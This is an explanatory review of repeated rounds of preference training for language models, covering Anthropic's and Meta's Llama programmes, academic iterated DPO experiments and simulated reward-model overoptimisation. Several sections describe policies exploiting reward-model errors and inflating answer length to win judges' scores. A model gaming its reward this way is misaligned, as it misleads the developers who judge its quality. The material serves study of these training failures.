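*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked to the assistant and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies.

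Anthropic collected the helpfulness comparisons in three batches. The first had 44,000 comparisons of replies from the starting model, which Anthropic had trained to behave as if every conversation began with a prompt describing a good assistant. The second had 52,000 comparisons, mostly of best-of-16 replies from the same model. The third had 22,000 comparisons of replies from RLHF policies, which Anthropic replaced roughly weekly for about five weeks.

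Anthropic replaced the policies so often because its reward models became unreliable at high scores. To study the problem, Bai and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each half of their comparisons. They trained a policy on the first reward model's scores, then scored its replies with the second. The two sets of scores were similar for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's scores were higher, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. The test can miss errors that both reward models share.

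Bai and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of data about high-scoring replies. In a hypothetical example, a reward model has seen thousands of pairs of mediocre replies in which the longer one was better, but very few pairs of excellent replies. Length therefore predicts quality in most of its data. But a policy trained on its scores soon writes only long, polished replies, and length may not predict which of those are better.

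Good replies are also harder to rank. The final reward model agreed with the crowdworkers on 74% of test pairs from the first batch, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Even a perfect reward model would probably show some decline, because two good replies are often close in quality and people disagree about which is better.

Crowdworkers also compared snapshots of the policy from different points in training. They found large improvements, but smaller than the reward model predicted. Much of the gap arose because the test prompts differed from the conversations crowdworkers had, so the reward model's errors account for only part of it.

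Anthropic responded by collecting comparisons on the best current policy, adding them to the existing ones, fitting new reward models to the mixture and training new policies. Bai and colleagues called this iterated online RLHF, although they retrained the reward model and the policy from scratch at each iteration. Every policy started from the same early model, and the KL penalty measured distance from that model. This is the fixed-reference case, in which earlier rounds affect the result only through their data. Most of the data was also older, since the weekly policies supplied only 22,000 of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons used for the final model.

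Although the reference was fixed, the KL penalty constrained the policy only weakly. The KL weight was 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty typically lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. Bai and colleagues suspected that they could have dropped the penalty. With such a small weight, the policy that exactly maximized the objective of even one round would be extremely narrow. The limited length of training probably did more than the penalty to keep the policy varied.

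### A comparison with equal amounts of data

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final online model to an earlier one trained without the third batch. But the online model had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test. One policy used a reward model fitted to about 44,000 comparisons from the first batch alone. The other used a reward model fitted to the same number of comparisons, about 15,000 from each of the three batches. Both runs used identical settings and trained only for helpfulness. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy with the mixed data.

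This experiment is close to the fair test of repetition described earlier, because it fixes the amount of data and varies the source. It shows that comparisons of better replies are more useful than the same number of comparisons of the starting model's replies. It can't show how much of the gain came from the weekly updates, because another third of the mixture came from best-of-16 sampling, which doesn't need an RLHF policy. A third arm, with half its data from each of the first two batches, would have helped to separate the two effects.

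The later batches may also have benefited from better labelling, since Bai and colleagues warn that the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project. The test measured only which policy people preferred, so a policy that gave the same excellent reply every time could have won easily.

### Falling entropy and older snapshots

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic observed that RLHF tends to lower a policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over different responses. They worried mainly that a narrower policy would produce less diverse data for the next round. They partly addressed this by showing crowdworkers replies from several models at once, including snapshots from different points in training and from different iterations.

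The two-answer example shows why sampling from old snapshots could help: it restores comparisons between different answers, which a narrow policy rarely produces. After five rounds with an updated reference, two samples from the policy differ only about 1% of the time. They differ 27% of the time if one of them comes from the one-round policy instead, and 50% of the time if it comes from the original policy.

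Including older snapshots means that fewer replies come from the latest policy, whose mistakes the developer most needs to find. Anthropic also used crowdworkers' choices between snapshots to track the project's progress. Bai and colleagues write only that using several models would "(perhaps) improve data diversity", and they did not test a version of the programme without the older snapshots.

One experiment in the paper bears on coverage, but it involves only one round. Starting from models already trained on Python code, Bai and colleagues applied RLHF using only the first two batches of data, then measured pass@k on short programming problems. They expected lower entropy to make the results sensitive to sampling settings, so they tried ten combinations of settings for each model and number of attempts, and kept the best. The largest RLHF model outperformed the model it was trained from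 at every number of attempts up to 100.

Falling entropy therefore does not necessarily reduce the number of problems a model can solve. The advantage was modest, though, and prompting the starting model with a few examples of good assistance worked slightly better. The preference data also contained almost no code, so this experiment provides little evidence about what happens on the kinds of prompts that labellers judged.

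### Llama 2 and the lost rhymes

Meta's programme was larger. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive RLHF versions of a chat model, RLHF-V1 to V5, and a collection of 1.4 million comparisons. In weekly batches, labellers wrote prompts and chose between responses from two variants of the model, sampled at different temperatures to increase variety. Before training each new version, Meta gathered comparisons of responses from the current one to keep its reward models accurate.

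Meta used only rejection sampling for RLHF through V4. For each prompt, the most recent model wrote $K$ responses, a reward model scored them, and Meta fine-tuned a model to imitate the highest-scoring one. For the last version, Meta also ran PPO on the model trained with rejection sampling. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the samples. Smaller models were trained on its selected responses, so any loss of diversity in the large model could pass to them.

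This procedure resembles the retraining loops that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, but its selection is stricter, because rejection sampling always takes the top-scoring candidate, while a person in their loop sometimes picks a less favoured one. Suppose two kinds of answer are equally common and the reward model always scores the first kind higher. With ten samples per prompt, the second kind is selected only when all ten samples belong to it, which happens about 0.1% of the time. Real scores overlap, because the reward model judges each text separately and a good example of the second kind can outscore a poor example of the first.

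Up to and including V3, Meta trained each version of Llama 2-Chat only on responses from the previous version. The model kept improving overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. As scored by Meta's own reward models, Llama 2-Chat overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. The average score therefore didn't reveal the loss, which Meta's researchers noticed only by reading the outputs.

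Touvron and colleagues call the problem forgetting, which in machine learning usually means that new training has overwritten something in a model's weights. They also write, in a passage on temperature, that each RLHF version started from "the base model". They don't specify whether this was the pretrained or the SFT model, but either way V3 did not start from V2's weights. A skill could still disappear through the training data. If V2 seldom wrote good rhymes, or the reward model gave them no higher scores, V3's training data would contain few of them.

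Small losses can accumulate in this way even when no one prefers unrhymed poems. Suppose each version rhymes 90% as often as the samples it learns from. After three versions, 73% of the original rhyming remains, and after ten, 35%. Samples from earlier versions keep more of the rhyming because they have been through fewer rounds of copying.

From V4 on, Meta added the best samples from all earlier versions. Touvron and colleagues report that this improved the model considerably and fixed the earlier problems, but they published no figures. They also describe no test that changed only the pool of samples, and the newer version presumably had more preference data and better reward models as well. The repair is plausible, and Ferbach and colleagues' theory gives some reason to expect it, since mixing in data from a fixed reference limits how far repeated training can drift. But that guarantee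 does not extend to Meta's mixture, because a reward model had already selected the older samples.

A model that loses the ability to rhyme has lost a skill, but not necessarily variety, since it could still write a hundred very different poems that don't rhyme. The loss still matters for coverage, because someone who asks for a rhyming poem can no longer get an acceptable one, however many times they try.

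Touvron and colleagues at Meta also checked for overoptimisation by scoring successive versions of the model with a second, more general reward model, which they had trained on public preference data. If the model were exploiting errors in Meta's own reward models, the two sets of scores should have diverged. They saw no divergence and suggested that the repeated updates might be helping to prevent it. This is consistent with Anthropic's reasons for collecting new comparisons, although Meta did not have a training run without repeated updates as a control.

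### Factual and creative prompts

The Llama 2 paper also measured variety directly across several rounds. Touvron and colleagues compared the SFT model with successive RLHF versions on 10 creative prompts, such as a request for a poem, and 10 factual ones, such as a question about a capital city. They sampled 25 responses to each prompt at fifteen temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5 and calculated Self-BLEU, which measures word overlap, so a lower score means more variety.

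Raising the temperature normally makes responses more varied, which lowers Self-BLEU. On creative prompts, it still lowered Self-BLEU after RLHF, much as it did for the SFT model. On factual prompts, temperature had less effect in successive versions, until the model gave much the same response even at high settings.

The formula for a single round predicts a difference of this kind, because variety falls fastest where the gaps in reward are large. A correct capital city should score well above a wrong one, while two competent poems may score about the same. Temperature divides the logarithm of the odds, so temperatures in the usual range have little effect once one answer dominates. At a temperature of 1.5, an answer with a probability of 73% drops to 66%, but one with a probability of 99.3%, the figure after five rounds in the two-answer example, drops only to 97%.

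For factual questions, this convergence is mostly welcome if the model has settled on the right answer. The result for creative prompts is encouraging, but Self-BLEU detects repeated wording, not repeated ideas, and ten prompts of each kind is a small sample. Later versions also differed from earlier ones in their data and reward models, not just their number of rounds, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of repetition.

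Meta adjusted its sampling temperature in response to the change. When Touvron and colleagues drew between 10 and 100 responses from an RLHF model, the best response scored highest at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3. The best temperature had shifted during training, so they concluded that developers need to readjust it as the rounds proceed. A higher temperature gives developers a wider range of responses to choose from in the next round, but it does little for prompts where one answer already dominates.

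Some of the variety that RLHF removed came from poor responses. The SFT model had learned from many human writers, including the weakest, and Touvron and colleagues found that the lowest-scoring responses progressively disappeared in later versions. Shypula and colleagues would not count this as lost diversity because they count only good responses, whereas Self-BLEU includes responses regardless of quality.

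### Llama 3's six rounds

Meta repeated the cycle six times for its next generation of models, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes more fully what each round reused. Labellers first compared responses from two models, which Meta had often trained on different mixtures of data to increase variety. They could also edit the winning response to improve it. Meta then trained a reward model from the pretrained model, using all the preference data collected so far.

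Meta next used rejection sampling, drawing between 10 and 30 responses to each prompt from the best available chat model, usually the one from the previous round, and selecting one with the reward model. It then ran SFT on these selections, other synthetic data and a small amount of human-written data, again starting from the pretrained model. The round ended with DPO at a beta of 0.1, mainly on the newest comparisons, so that the data matched the current policy more closely. Meta also averaged the weights of models from different experiments at each stage.

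By this description, only data carried over from one round to the next. In discussing the coding data, the paper does say that each round of fine-tuning built on the previous one, but it attributes this to improved models generating better synthetic data.

Restarting each round from the pretrained weights does not necessarily remove the effects of earlier rounds. DPO normally penalises movement away from the model it starts with, which here is the new SFT model. If SFT reproduced the previous policy exactly, the rewards from successive rounds would add up just as they do with an updated reference. Selecting the best of 10 to 30 responses would narrow the model further.

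Adding SFT data from other sources weakens this inheritance. In the two-answer example, suppose half the SFT data comes from the previous policy and half from a source in which both answers are equally common. Each round of preference training still multiplies the favoured answer's odds by 2.7, but its probability levels off at about 85%, after rising through 73%, 81% and 84% in the first three rounds. After five rounds, it would be 73% with a fixed reference and 99% with an updated one. The make-up of the SFT data can therefore matter as much as the choice of starting weights. A later section covers experiments that provide a more direct test by resetting the weights while holding other settings fixed.

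In Llama 3's early rounds, Meta found too many emojis and exclamation marks in this data, and an overly apologetic tone. It wrote rules to remove or alter the affected examples and limited the share of overused phrases such as "I'm sorry". It also grouped similar conversations and discarded near-duplicates, keeping the ones that scored highest for quality and difficulty. These steps target the data through which a stock phrase would pass from one round to the next. The paper doesn't report how common the phrases were in each round, so it is unclear whether their use was growing or had been high from the start.

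Other choices probably reduced variety. For both the reward model and DPO, Meta kept only pairs in which labellers rated one response "better" or "significantly better" than the other. Discarding the close pairs removes unreliable labels, but it also removes much of the evidence that two different responses can be about equally good. In later rounds, Meta added instructions during rejection sampling to steer responses towards a preferred tone, style or format. For prompts in languages other than English, it tried random temperatures between 0.2 and 1 in early rounds, then fixed the temperature at 0.6 in the last round because responses sampled at higher temperatures were creative but tended to switch languages unnaturally. If a final model varied less than an early one, deliberate decisions like these might therefore be the reason.

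For coding, at least, another round of training at Meta was useful when it gave the model information it didn't already have. In initial experiments, training the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own coding data did not help and sometimes made it worse. Meta then ran the generated programs and tests, gave the model any error messages, and kept only the dialogues that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision.

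### Repeated rounds since 2024

By the time of Llama 3, several large developers were using repeated rounds. In 2024 the researcher Nathan Lambert described them in his newsletter, Interconnects, as part of a new default recipe. He counted six rounds for Llama 3.1, five for Llama 2 and four for Nvidia's Nemotron, and reported that Apple was doing much the same. He gave largely practical reasons, namely that annotation companies deliver data in batches and that several small training runs carry less risk than one large run at the end. On this account, the number of rounds depended on delivery schedules and caution as much as on any finding about how many were best.

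The same article argued that fears of "model collapse", in which models degrade by training on their own output, are overblown because collapse happens only in contrived settings where developers throw away the original data. Llama 2's V3 is a mild counterexample from a real programme. Meta kept its preference data but fine-tuned the model only on the latest version's samples, and it became worse at a skill while its overall scores rose.

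Leading recipes have since moved away from this pattern. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change through published accounts of well-known models. Much of the training now rewards correct answers to problems whose answers can be checked, such as maths problems, so no one needs to compare two responses. In the table, RL means reinforcement learning of any kind, and distillation means training one model to match another's outputs.

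| Model | Main stages after pretraining | What repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | Rejection sampling, SFT, DPO | The whole cycle, six times |
| Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025) | SFT, DPO, RL on checkable answers | Nothing |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | SFT, reasoning RL, SFT on selected samples, final RL | SFT and RL, with different data |
| GLM-5 (2026) | SFT, then RL for reasoning, for agent tasks and for general use | RL, with a different aim each time |
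| MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) | RL on three specialist models, SFT on their outputs, final RL | RL, before and after the merger |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | SFT, distillation from more than ten specialists | The distillation, twice |

In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers says that DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes around the time of DeepSeek R1, with Olmo 3 an exception. Developers now usually use preferences as one of the rewards in RL. Lambert adds that reward models still exist but are no longer the main target, and guesses that developers still use some human comparisons alongside a larger amount of synthetic data. His account is limited to what developers have made public.

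None of the six 2026 recipes in the survey lists repeated cycles of new human comparisons, although outlines this short could easily omit them. Several do repeat the sampling and retraining. For example, DeepSeek R1's developers trained a model with RL, used its best outputs for SFT and then ran RL again. Training on selected outputs can pass on a model's habits, as it can in Llama 3's rejection sampling. But a loss of variety after this sequence could come from the checkable rewards, the SFT or the general RL at the end, so it would not by itself be evidence about repeated preference rounds.

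The newest common step is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which Xiaomi introduced with MiMo Flash v2 in January 2026 and DeepSeek adopted for V4 in April. The developer trains separate specialist models in areas such as maths and coding. A general model then writes its own responses, and training moves its probability for each token closer to the relevant specialist's. Lambert and Timbers think the method spread partly because training on maths, code and agent tasks in one run eventually improves some skills at the expense of others. Specialists also let large organisations divide the work between teams.

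The measure of closeness is reverse KL divergence, which Kruszewski and colleagues blame for lost variety. A student that matched its teachers perfectly would keep all their variety, but one that matched them imperfectly could produce a narrower range of responses. Nemotron 3 Ultra's developers distil the teachers into a student, refresh the teachers and then distil again. If the refreshed teachers start from the first student, the second student could also lack any responses the first one lost, even though no one has collected new preferences.

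## Repeated preference training on maths, code and instruction data

Anthropic and Meta changed so much between rounds that their papers can't show the effect of repetition alone. Academic experiments on smaller open models change less between rounds, and some measure the model after every round. The experiments that track diversity mostly use maths and code, where a program can check the answers without anyone having to compare them.

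### Three loops on four benchmarks

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B on GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), MATH (high-school competition problems), CommonsenseQA (five-option multiple-choice questions) and MBPP (short Python tasks).

Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on the solutions supplied with a benchmark. In each iteration, the latest model then wrote 50 answers to every training problem, and the researchers marked each answer right or wrong and trained the model on the results. Each iteration started from the previous one's weights and used the same problems.

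Wu and colleagues ran this loop in three ways. The first used only SFT, on the correct answers. The second used DPO on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, with a beta of 0.3, and the third alternated SFT and DPO. They count the initial fine-tuning as iteration 1, so their five iterations include four rounds on the model's own answers. In the alternating loop, only two of those four rounds use DPO. Their DPO formula measures movement from the SFT model, but they don't say whether that reference changed between rounds, which is the setting that matters most in the idealised model.

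The table gives Mistral-7B's accuracy with one answer per problem, before the loops and at the best iteration of each.

| Benchmark | Before | SFT loop | DPO loop | Alternating loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 73.4% | 77.8% | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| GSM8K | 61.8% | 68.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| MATH | 11.6% | 15.4% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| MBPP | 35.2% | 35.8% | 37.0% | 36.4% |

Every loop improved accuracy, but the table slightly overstates the gains because Wu and colleagues used the test problems to pick the best iteration. The largest gain on MBPP was nine problems out of 500. The MATH gains are also uncertain because those plotted in the version of the paper published in 2025 imply a starting score of 13.9% for Mistral, not 11.6%. Across models and benchmarks, accuracy levelled off or fell slightly after four or five iterations.

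No loop was best in every case. Wu and colleagues suggest that the loops with DPO do better when more than half of the starting model's sampled answers are correct, and that SFT does better otherwise. One of their own results is an exception: the alternating loop did best on MATH with Mistral, where only 14% of samples were correct. Theory doesn't obviously support the rule either. Huang et al. (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, prove that SFT-based self-improvement has the best possible worst-case guarantee when the starting model already covers good answers, while methods based on RLHF can work without that coverage by exploring. Wu and colleagues' loops sampled answers without any special incentive to explore, so the RLHF result may not apply to them.

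### Less variety among right and wrong answers

Wu and colleagues ran their main diversity tests on Mistral-7B. After each iteration, they sampled 50 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.75 and measured the diversity of correct and incorrect answers separately, using distinct n-grams and embedding distance. For GSM8K, they also calculated the share of distinct equations. Diversity fell in all three loops, among both correct and incorrect answers. The DPO loop kept slightly more variety of meaning than the SFT loop, so these results are poor evidence that preference training in particular causes the narrowing.

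Part of the fall in diversity among correct answers could be an artefact. As a model improves, more of its 50 answers are correct, and a larger set tends to contain a higher proportion of repeats. If a model used five methods equally often, the number of distinct methods would be about 45% of the number of answers in a set of ten, but 12.5% in a set of forty. The set of incorrect answers shrinks, which should raise its scores, but those fell too. Average embedding distance isn't affected by set size in this way, and it also fell. The narrowing is probably real, but smaller than the n-gram and equation scores suggest.

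The loss of variety among correct answers is also greater than the idealised model predicts. Every correct answer gets the same label, and exact rounds don't change the odds between equally rewarded answers. The loss must therefore come from how real training departs from the exact solution, perhaps through chance in sampling or gradient steps that favour common answers.

Human preferences would change this in ways the experiment can't show, because a marking program ignores style and applies the same standard every time. A person shown two correct solutions will usually prefer one, perhaps because it is shorter or clearer, and if that preference is consistent, it adds pressure towards one style. But people also disagree with each other, and the theory of mixed preferences gives some reason to think that disagreement can preserve variety.

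Wu and colleagues also did not run a single-round control with the same amount of training, so some or all of the decline might have happened without repeated rounds.

### Problems the starting model could already solve

Higher accuracy might mean that a model has learned to solve harder problems, or that it more often picks a solution it could already produce. To distinguish these, Wu and colleagues collected the problems that each later model solved but the fine-tuned starting model got wrong with its single most likely answer. They then gave the starting model between 2 and 64 attempts at each problem. With 64 attempts, it solved nearly all of them. They concluded that the repeated training mostly makes the model better at selecting among answers it could already produce.

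One of their examples is a question about how many grams of crisps someone can eat with 200 calories left for the day. The right answer is 48. Early versions of the model gave 1,050 as their most likely answer, but 48 was among their other samples.

The result is less informative on some benchmarks than on others. CommonsenseQA has only five options per question, so a model guessing at random would almost certainly pick the right one within 64 attempts. The maths benchmarks are a better test because the answers are open-ended. Even there, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Raising that 5% to 60% would be a large improvement for anyone who asks the model only once, whether or not it counts as a new ability.

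The experiment also compares the models in only one direction. Wu and colleagues don't report whether the starting model could solve any problems within 64 attempts that the later model could not, which would show a loss of coverage.

### From school arithmetic to algebra

Next, Wu and colleagues took the Mistral models trained on GSM8K and tested them on the algebra problems in MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Overall accuracy fell with further iterations of the SFT and alternating loops but rose with DPO. They then calculated a gap between the easiest and hardest levels,

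$$\text{disparity} = \frac{\text{accuracy at level 1} - \text{accuracy at level 5}}{\text{accuracy at level 1}},$$

and found that it widened in all three loops. For DPO, they concluded that the model was getting better at simple problems at the expense of complex ones.

The disparity can grow even when a model improves on both easy and hard problems. In an invented example, accuracy rises from 40% to 50% at level 1 and from 10% to 11% at level 5, and the disparity grows from 0.75 to 0.78. The safer conclusion from a wider gap is that accuracy improved more on easy problems than on hard ones.

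Wu and colleagues suspect that lost diversity causes the poor transfer, but the DPO loop reduced diversity and still improved performance on algebra overall. They also trained a much larger model, LLaMA-2-70B, for five iterations with the alternating loop. Its solutions became less varied and its GSM8K accuracy peaked at the fourth iteration, but its accuracy on MATH improved, whereas the same loop had harmed the 7B model's transfer. *Reversal Is Structural* argues that such regressions are not a statistical quirk. It maps problems onto a graph of prerequisite concepts and finds the losses concentrated in one part of the graph.

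### Six iterations with the previous model as reference

The closest study to a replication is *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025). The two papers share an author and both use Mistral-7B, so it isn't independent, but it settles some of the questions about the set-up. Qin and colleagues ran up to six iterations of DPO on GSM8K and MATH, using the previous iteration's model as both the starting point and the reference. They added a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of correct answers.

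Diversity again declined with each iteration. Accuracy rose by 10 to 12 points on GSM8K and 2 to 4 on MATH, and typically peaked between the fourth and sixth iterations. Diversity declined more steeply when the model wrote 50 answers per problem than when it wrote 10, even though each iteration used at most five new pairs per problem in both cases. This may be because, with more answers, more problems had both the right and the wrong answer needed to form a pair, so the model trained on more pairs. Each iteration also trained on all the pairs collected so far, so later iterations were longer than early ones.

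DIVE also reports the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 50 attempts, which Wu and colleagues' paper does not. This share stayed stable across iterations, at about 97.5% on GSM8K and about 60% on MATH. The GSM8K share had little room to rise, but it could have fallen. The models were losing different ways to solve a problem while still solving about as many problems. That loss matters little to someone who wants a correct answer, but it matters more to a developer who wants the next round's data to contain several approaches.

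Diversity fell most on easy problems. On problems the model solved in at least 80% of attempts, diversity fell by 44% among correct answers and 53% among incorrect ones. On problems it solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, diversity fell by 20% and 25%, respectively.

The choice of training answers also affects diversity. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) tracks Self-BLEU, where a higher score means less variety, over several rounds of self-training on maths. The score doubled from 0.32 to 0.64 when the model's answers were not filtered, reached about 0.40 when training kept only answers with the right result, and was 0.35 at round 5 when a program also checked the reasoning. Self-BLEU measures repeated wording, and the study compares filters rather than preference methods, but the results suggest that much of the loss of variety in unfiltered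 self-training comes from training on bad answers.

Accuracy can also fall with repeated training. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* describes reinforcement learning on programming tasks in ten consecutive campaigns of 20 steps, using Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Single-attempt accuracy peaked within tens of steps and then fell, sometimes almost to zero. The training used the basic REINFORCE algorithm with a pass-or-fail reward and no preference pairs, so the result is a warning about repeated optimisation in general.

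### The same data in more rounds

For chat instructions, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, came closer to a fair test of repetition, but they measured scores and not variety. They kept the total number of preference pairs constant and varied the number of iterations those pairs were spread over. In each iteration, Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote new instructions and several answers to each, a reward model called PairRM picked the best and worst answers, and DPO trained the model on those pairs. The updated model became both the starting point and the reference for the next iteration.

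More iterations with fewer pairs per iteration gave higher peak scores on chat benchmarks and steadier training. Shrinking iterations below a certain size brought only marginal gains, and Shen and colleagues settled on 20,000 pairs per iteration. They attribute the improvement to both the fresh answers and the updated reference model. A single long round at a smaller beta would have helped separate these two explanations.

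Unlike the maths problems, the instructions were new in each round. But the model wrote them itself, so if its outputs were narrowing, the instructions might also have become less diverse. Shen and colleagues filtered them for variety, but filtering doesn't replace requests from real users.

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) provides a second comparison, between training Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one round on about 61,000 prompts and training it in three rounds that divided the prompts between them. In both cases the model wrote its own answers. The table gives win rates against answers from GPT-4 models, as judged by another model. AlpacaEval's figures are corrected for answer length. SimPO is a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy, and POWER-DL is Rashidinejad and Tian's own method, which they designed to resist errors caused by sparse data.

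| Benchmark and method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | One round, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, DPO | 40.0% | 42.2% | 42.4% | 44.2% |
| AlpacaEval, SimPO | 38.9% | 41.2% | 42.0% | 43.2% |
| AlpacaEval, POWER-DL | 41.4% | 43.5% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
| Arena-Hard, DPO | 31.6% | 37.8% | 38.8% | 38.4% |
| Arena-Hard, SimPO | 28.7% | 28.9% | 32.6% | 26.8% |
| Arena-Hard, POWER-DL | 34.4% | 39.8% | 42.1% | 41.5% |

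The untrained model scored 33.4% on AlpacaEval, so DPO gained 6.6 points in its first round, 2.1 in its second and 0.2 in its third. One would expect gains to shrink in the idealised model when one answer already dominates, but also in almost any training run. POWER-DL, however, gained more in its third round than in its second.

The results in the last column support repetition less. One round on all the prompts beat three rounds for every method on AlpacaEval, while three rounds did better for every method on Arena-Hard, though only SimPO's lead was large. Most of these differences are within about one and a half standard errors, since AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard has 500. Rashidinejad and Tian report the two set-ups separately and may have tuned them differently. Even so, the results make it hard to treat AIPO's advantage for smaller rounds as a general rule. SimPO has no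 reference model to update, so fresh answers are the more likely cause of its gain on Arena-Hard.

Later results also give reason not to read much into one sequence of scores. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, which averages each result over three training runs, the Arena-Hard score of one method, INPO, fell from 52.4% to 50.8% at the third iteration, while another method's AlpacaEval scores dipped at the second iteration and then recovered. Scores rose throughout in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025), but each iteration also added 10,000 selected examples to the data generated from a fixed set of 10,000 prompts.

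### Longer answers

The clearest side effect in the chat experiments is longer answers. When Shen and colleagues replaced other models' answers with Mistral's own in one single-round test, average length rose from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 8.8 points, but the length-corrected rate rose by only 2.9, so much of the apparent improvement came from writing more. Answers therefore start getting longer in the first round, as soon as the training data is on-policy.

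Shen and colleagues found that the growth in answer length became worse over repeated iterations. However, they compared those runs with shorter single-round runs, and they attribute the growth to the greater number of training steps. Their result therefore doesn't show that dividing the same training into more rounds makes answers longer.

Other groups have seen similar growth in answer length. In *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025), Zephyr-7B's answers became much longer in the last iterations, and its length-corrected win rate fell below that of earlier iterations. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the repeated-DPO baseline in *MaPPO* (2025) had a raw win rate of 57.0% but a length-corrected win rate of 33.8%.

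Longer answers also make variety harder to measure. A long text repeats more of its words and phrases than a short one, so distinct n-gram scores can fall across rounds even if the model's ideas stay just as varied.

A small, consistent taste for length in the reward model would be enough to cause steady growth, since the same bias acts in every round. Shen and colleagues suspect the DPO loss instead. When a model writes both answers in a pair, the answers are very alike, with an average similarity of 0.86 against 0.64 for pairs written by other models. The reward model struggles to rank them, and DPO still tries to force them apart. Their remedy adds a coefficient $\alpha$ to the DPO loss:

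$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log o - (1+\alpha)\log o_{\text{ref}}]\big),$$

where $o$ and $o_{\text{ref}}$ are again the odds of the winning answer under the policy and the reference. They also add a term that raises the probability of winning answers. The combination gave much shorter answers at a given level of performance.

It might also narrow the model faster. Without the extra term, the exact solution of the new loss is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1+\alpha}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so every round strengthens the reference model's existing preferences. This favours short answers, which usually have a higher total probability than long ones, but it also favours any other common answer. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 and an updated reference, a 60–40 split between two answers would become 66–34 after five rounds even if the reward model scored them equally. Shen and colleagues did not measure diversity,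 so whether this happens in practice is unknown.

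## Four simulated rounds judged by a known reward

Rising scores in the chat experiments are hard to interpret because the models that judged the answers may have favoured length or style over quality. Wolf and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating the whole process, including the people. They defined true quality as the score from one large reward model, so they could check throughout training whether a policy was improving or only exploiting its training reward. They also compared resetting the weights with carrying them over between rounds.

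### A large reward model in place of people

The method comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring true quality at many points in many training runs would take a huge number of human comparisons. Gao and his co-authors at OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to pick the better response in each pair. They trained smaller reward models on those choices, trained policies to score well on the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model. As training went on, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

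The gold model is usually much larger than the models that learn from it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference in size imitates the way human preferences are too complex for a reward model of limited size to capture. A trained reward model as large as the gold model might copy it so well that a policy would find little to exploit.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the trained reward models had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating preference training. In each round, the gold model supplied preferences on 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps with PPO. They ran four rounds and usually repeated all four with eight random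 seeds. Every 300 steps, they tested the policy on 2,000 instructions not used in training.

### Later reward models were harder to exploit

In the basic version, each round's reward model was trained on all the comparisons so far, and the policy restarted from the SFT model. The gap between the trained and gold rewards narrowed from round to round. Policies also scored higher on the gold reward at a given KL divergence from the SFT model, although the gains diminished after about three rounds.

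The difference was greatest far from the SFT model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL passed about 200 and eventually became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL. At a KL of 200, the typical token (a word or piece of a word) in a response was at least twice as likely under the trained policy as under the SFT model, since responses had at most 256 tokens.

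Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on training. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of trained and gold scores. They rescaled both sets to the same mean and variance, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions match:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,g)].$$

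Here $r$ and $r'$ are trained scores, $g$ and $g'$ are gold scores, and $k$ measures how close two numbers are. The discrepancy first fell as the policy moved towards the kind of text in the reward model's training data, then rose again at high KL. This rise occurred in every round and was fastest in the first, so even the fourth reward model had errors the policy could exploit.

This measure compares the two collections of scores without matching them by response. A reward model that ranked three responses in reverse order could therefore produce the same three scores as the gold model and have a discrepancy of zero. The measure is useful alongside the average gold score, but a low value doesn't show that a reward model is accurate.

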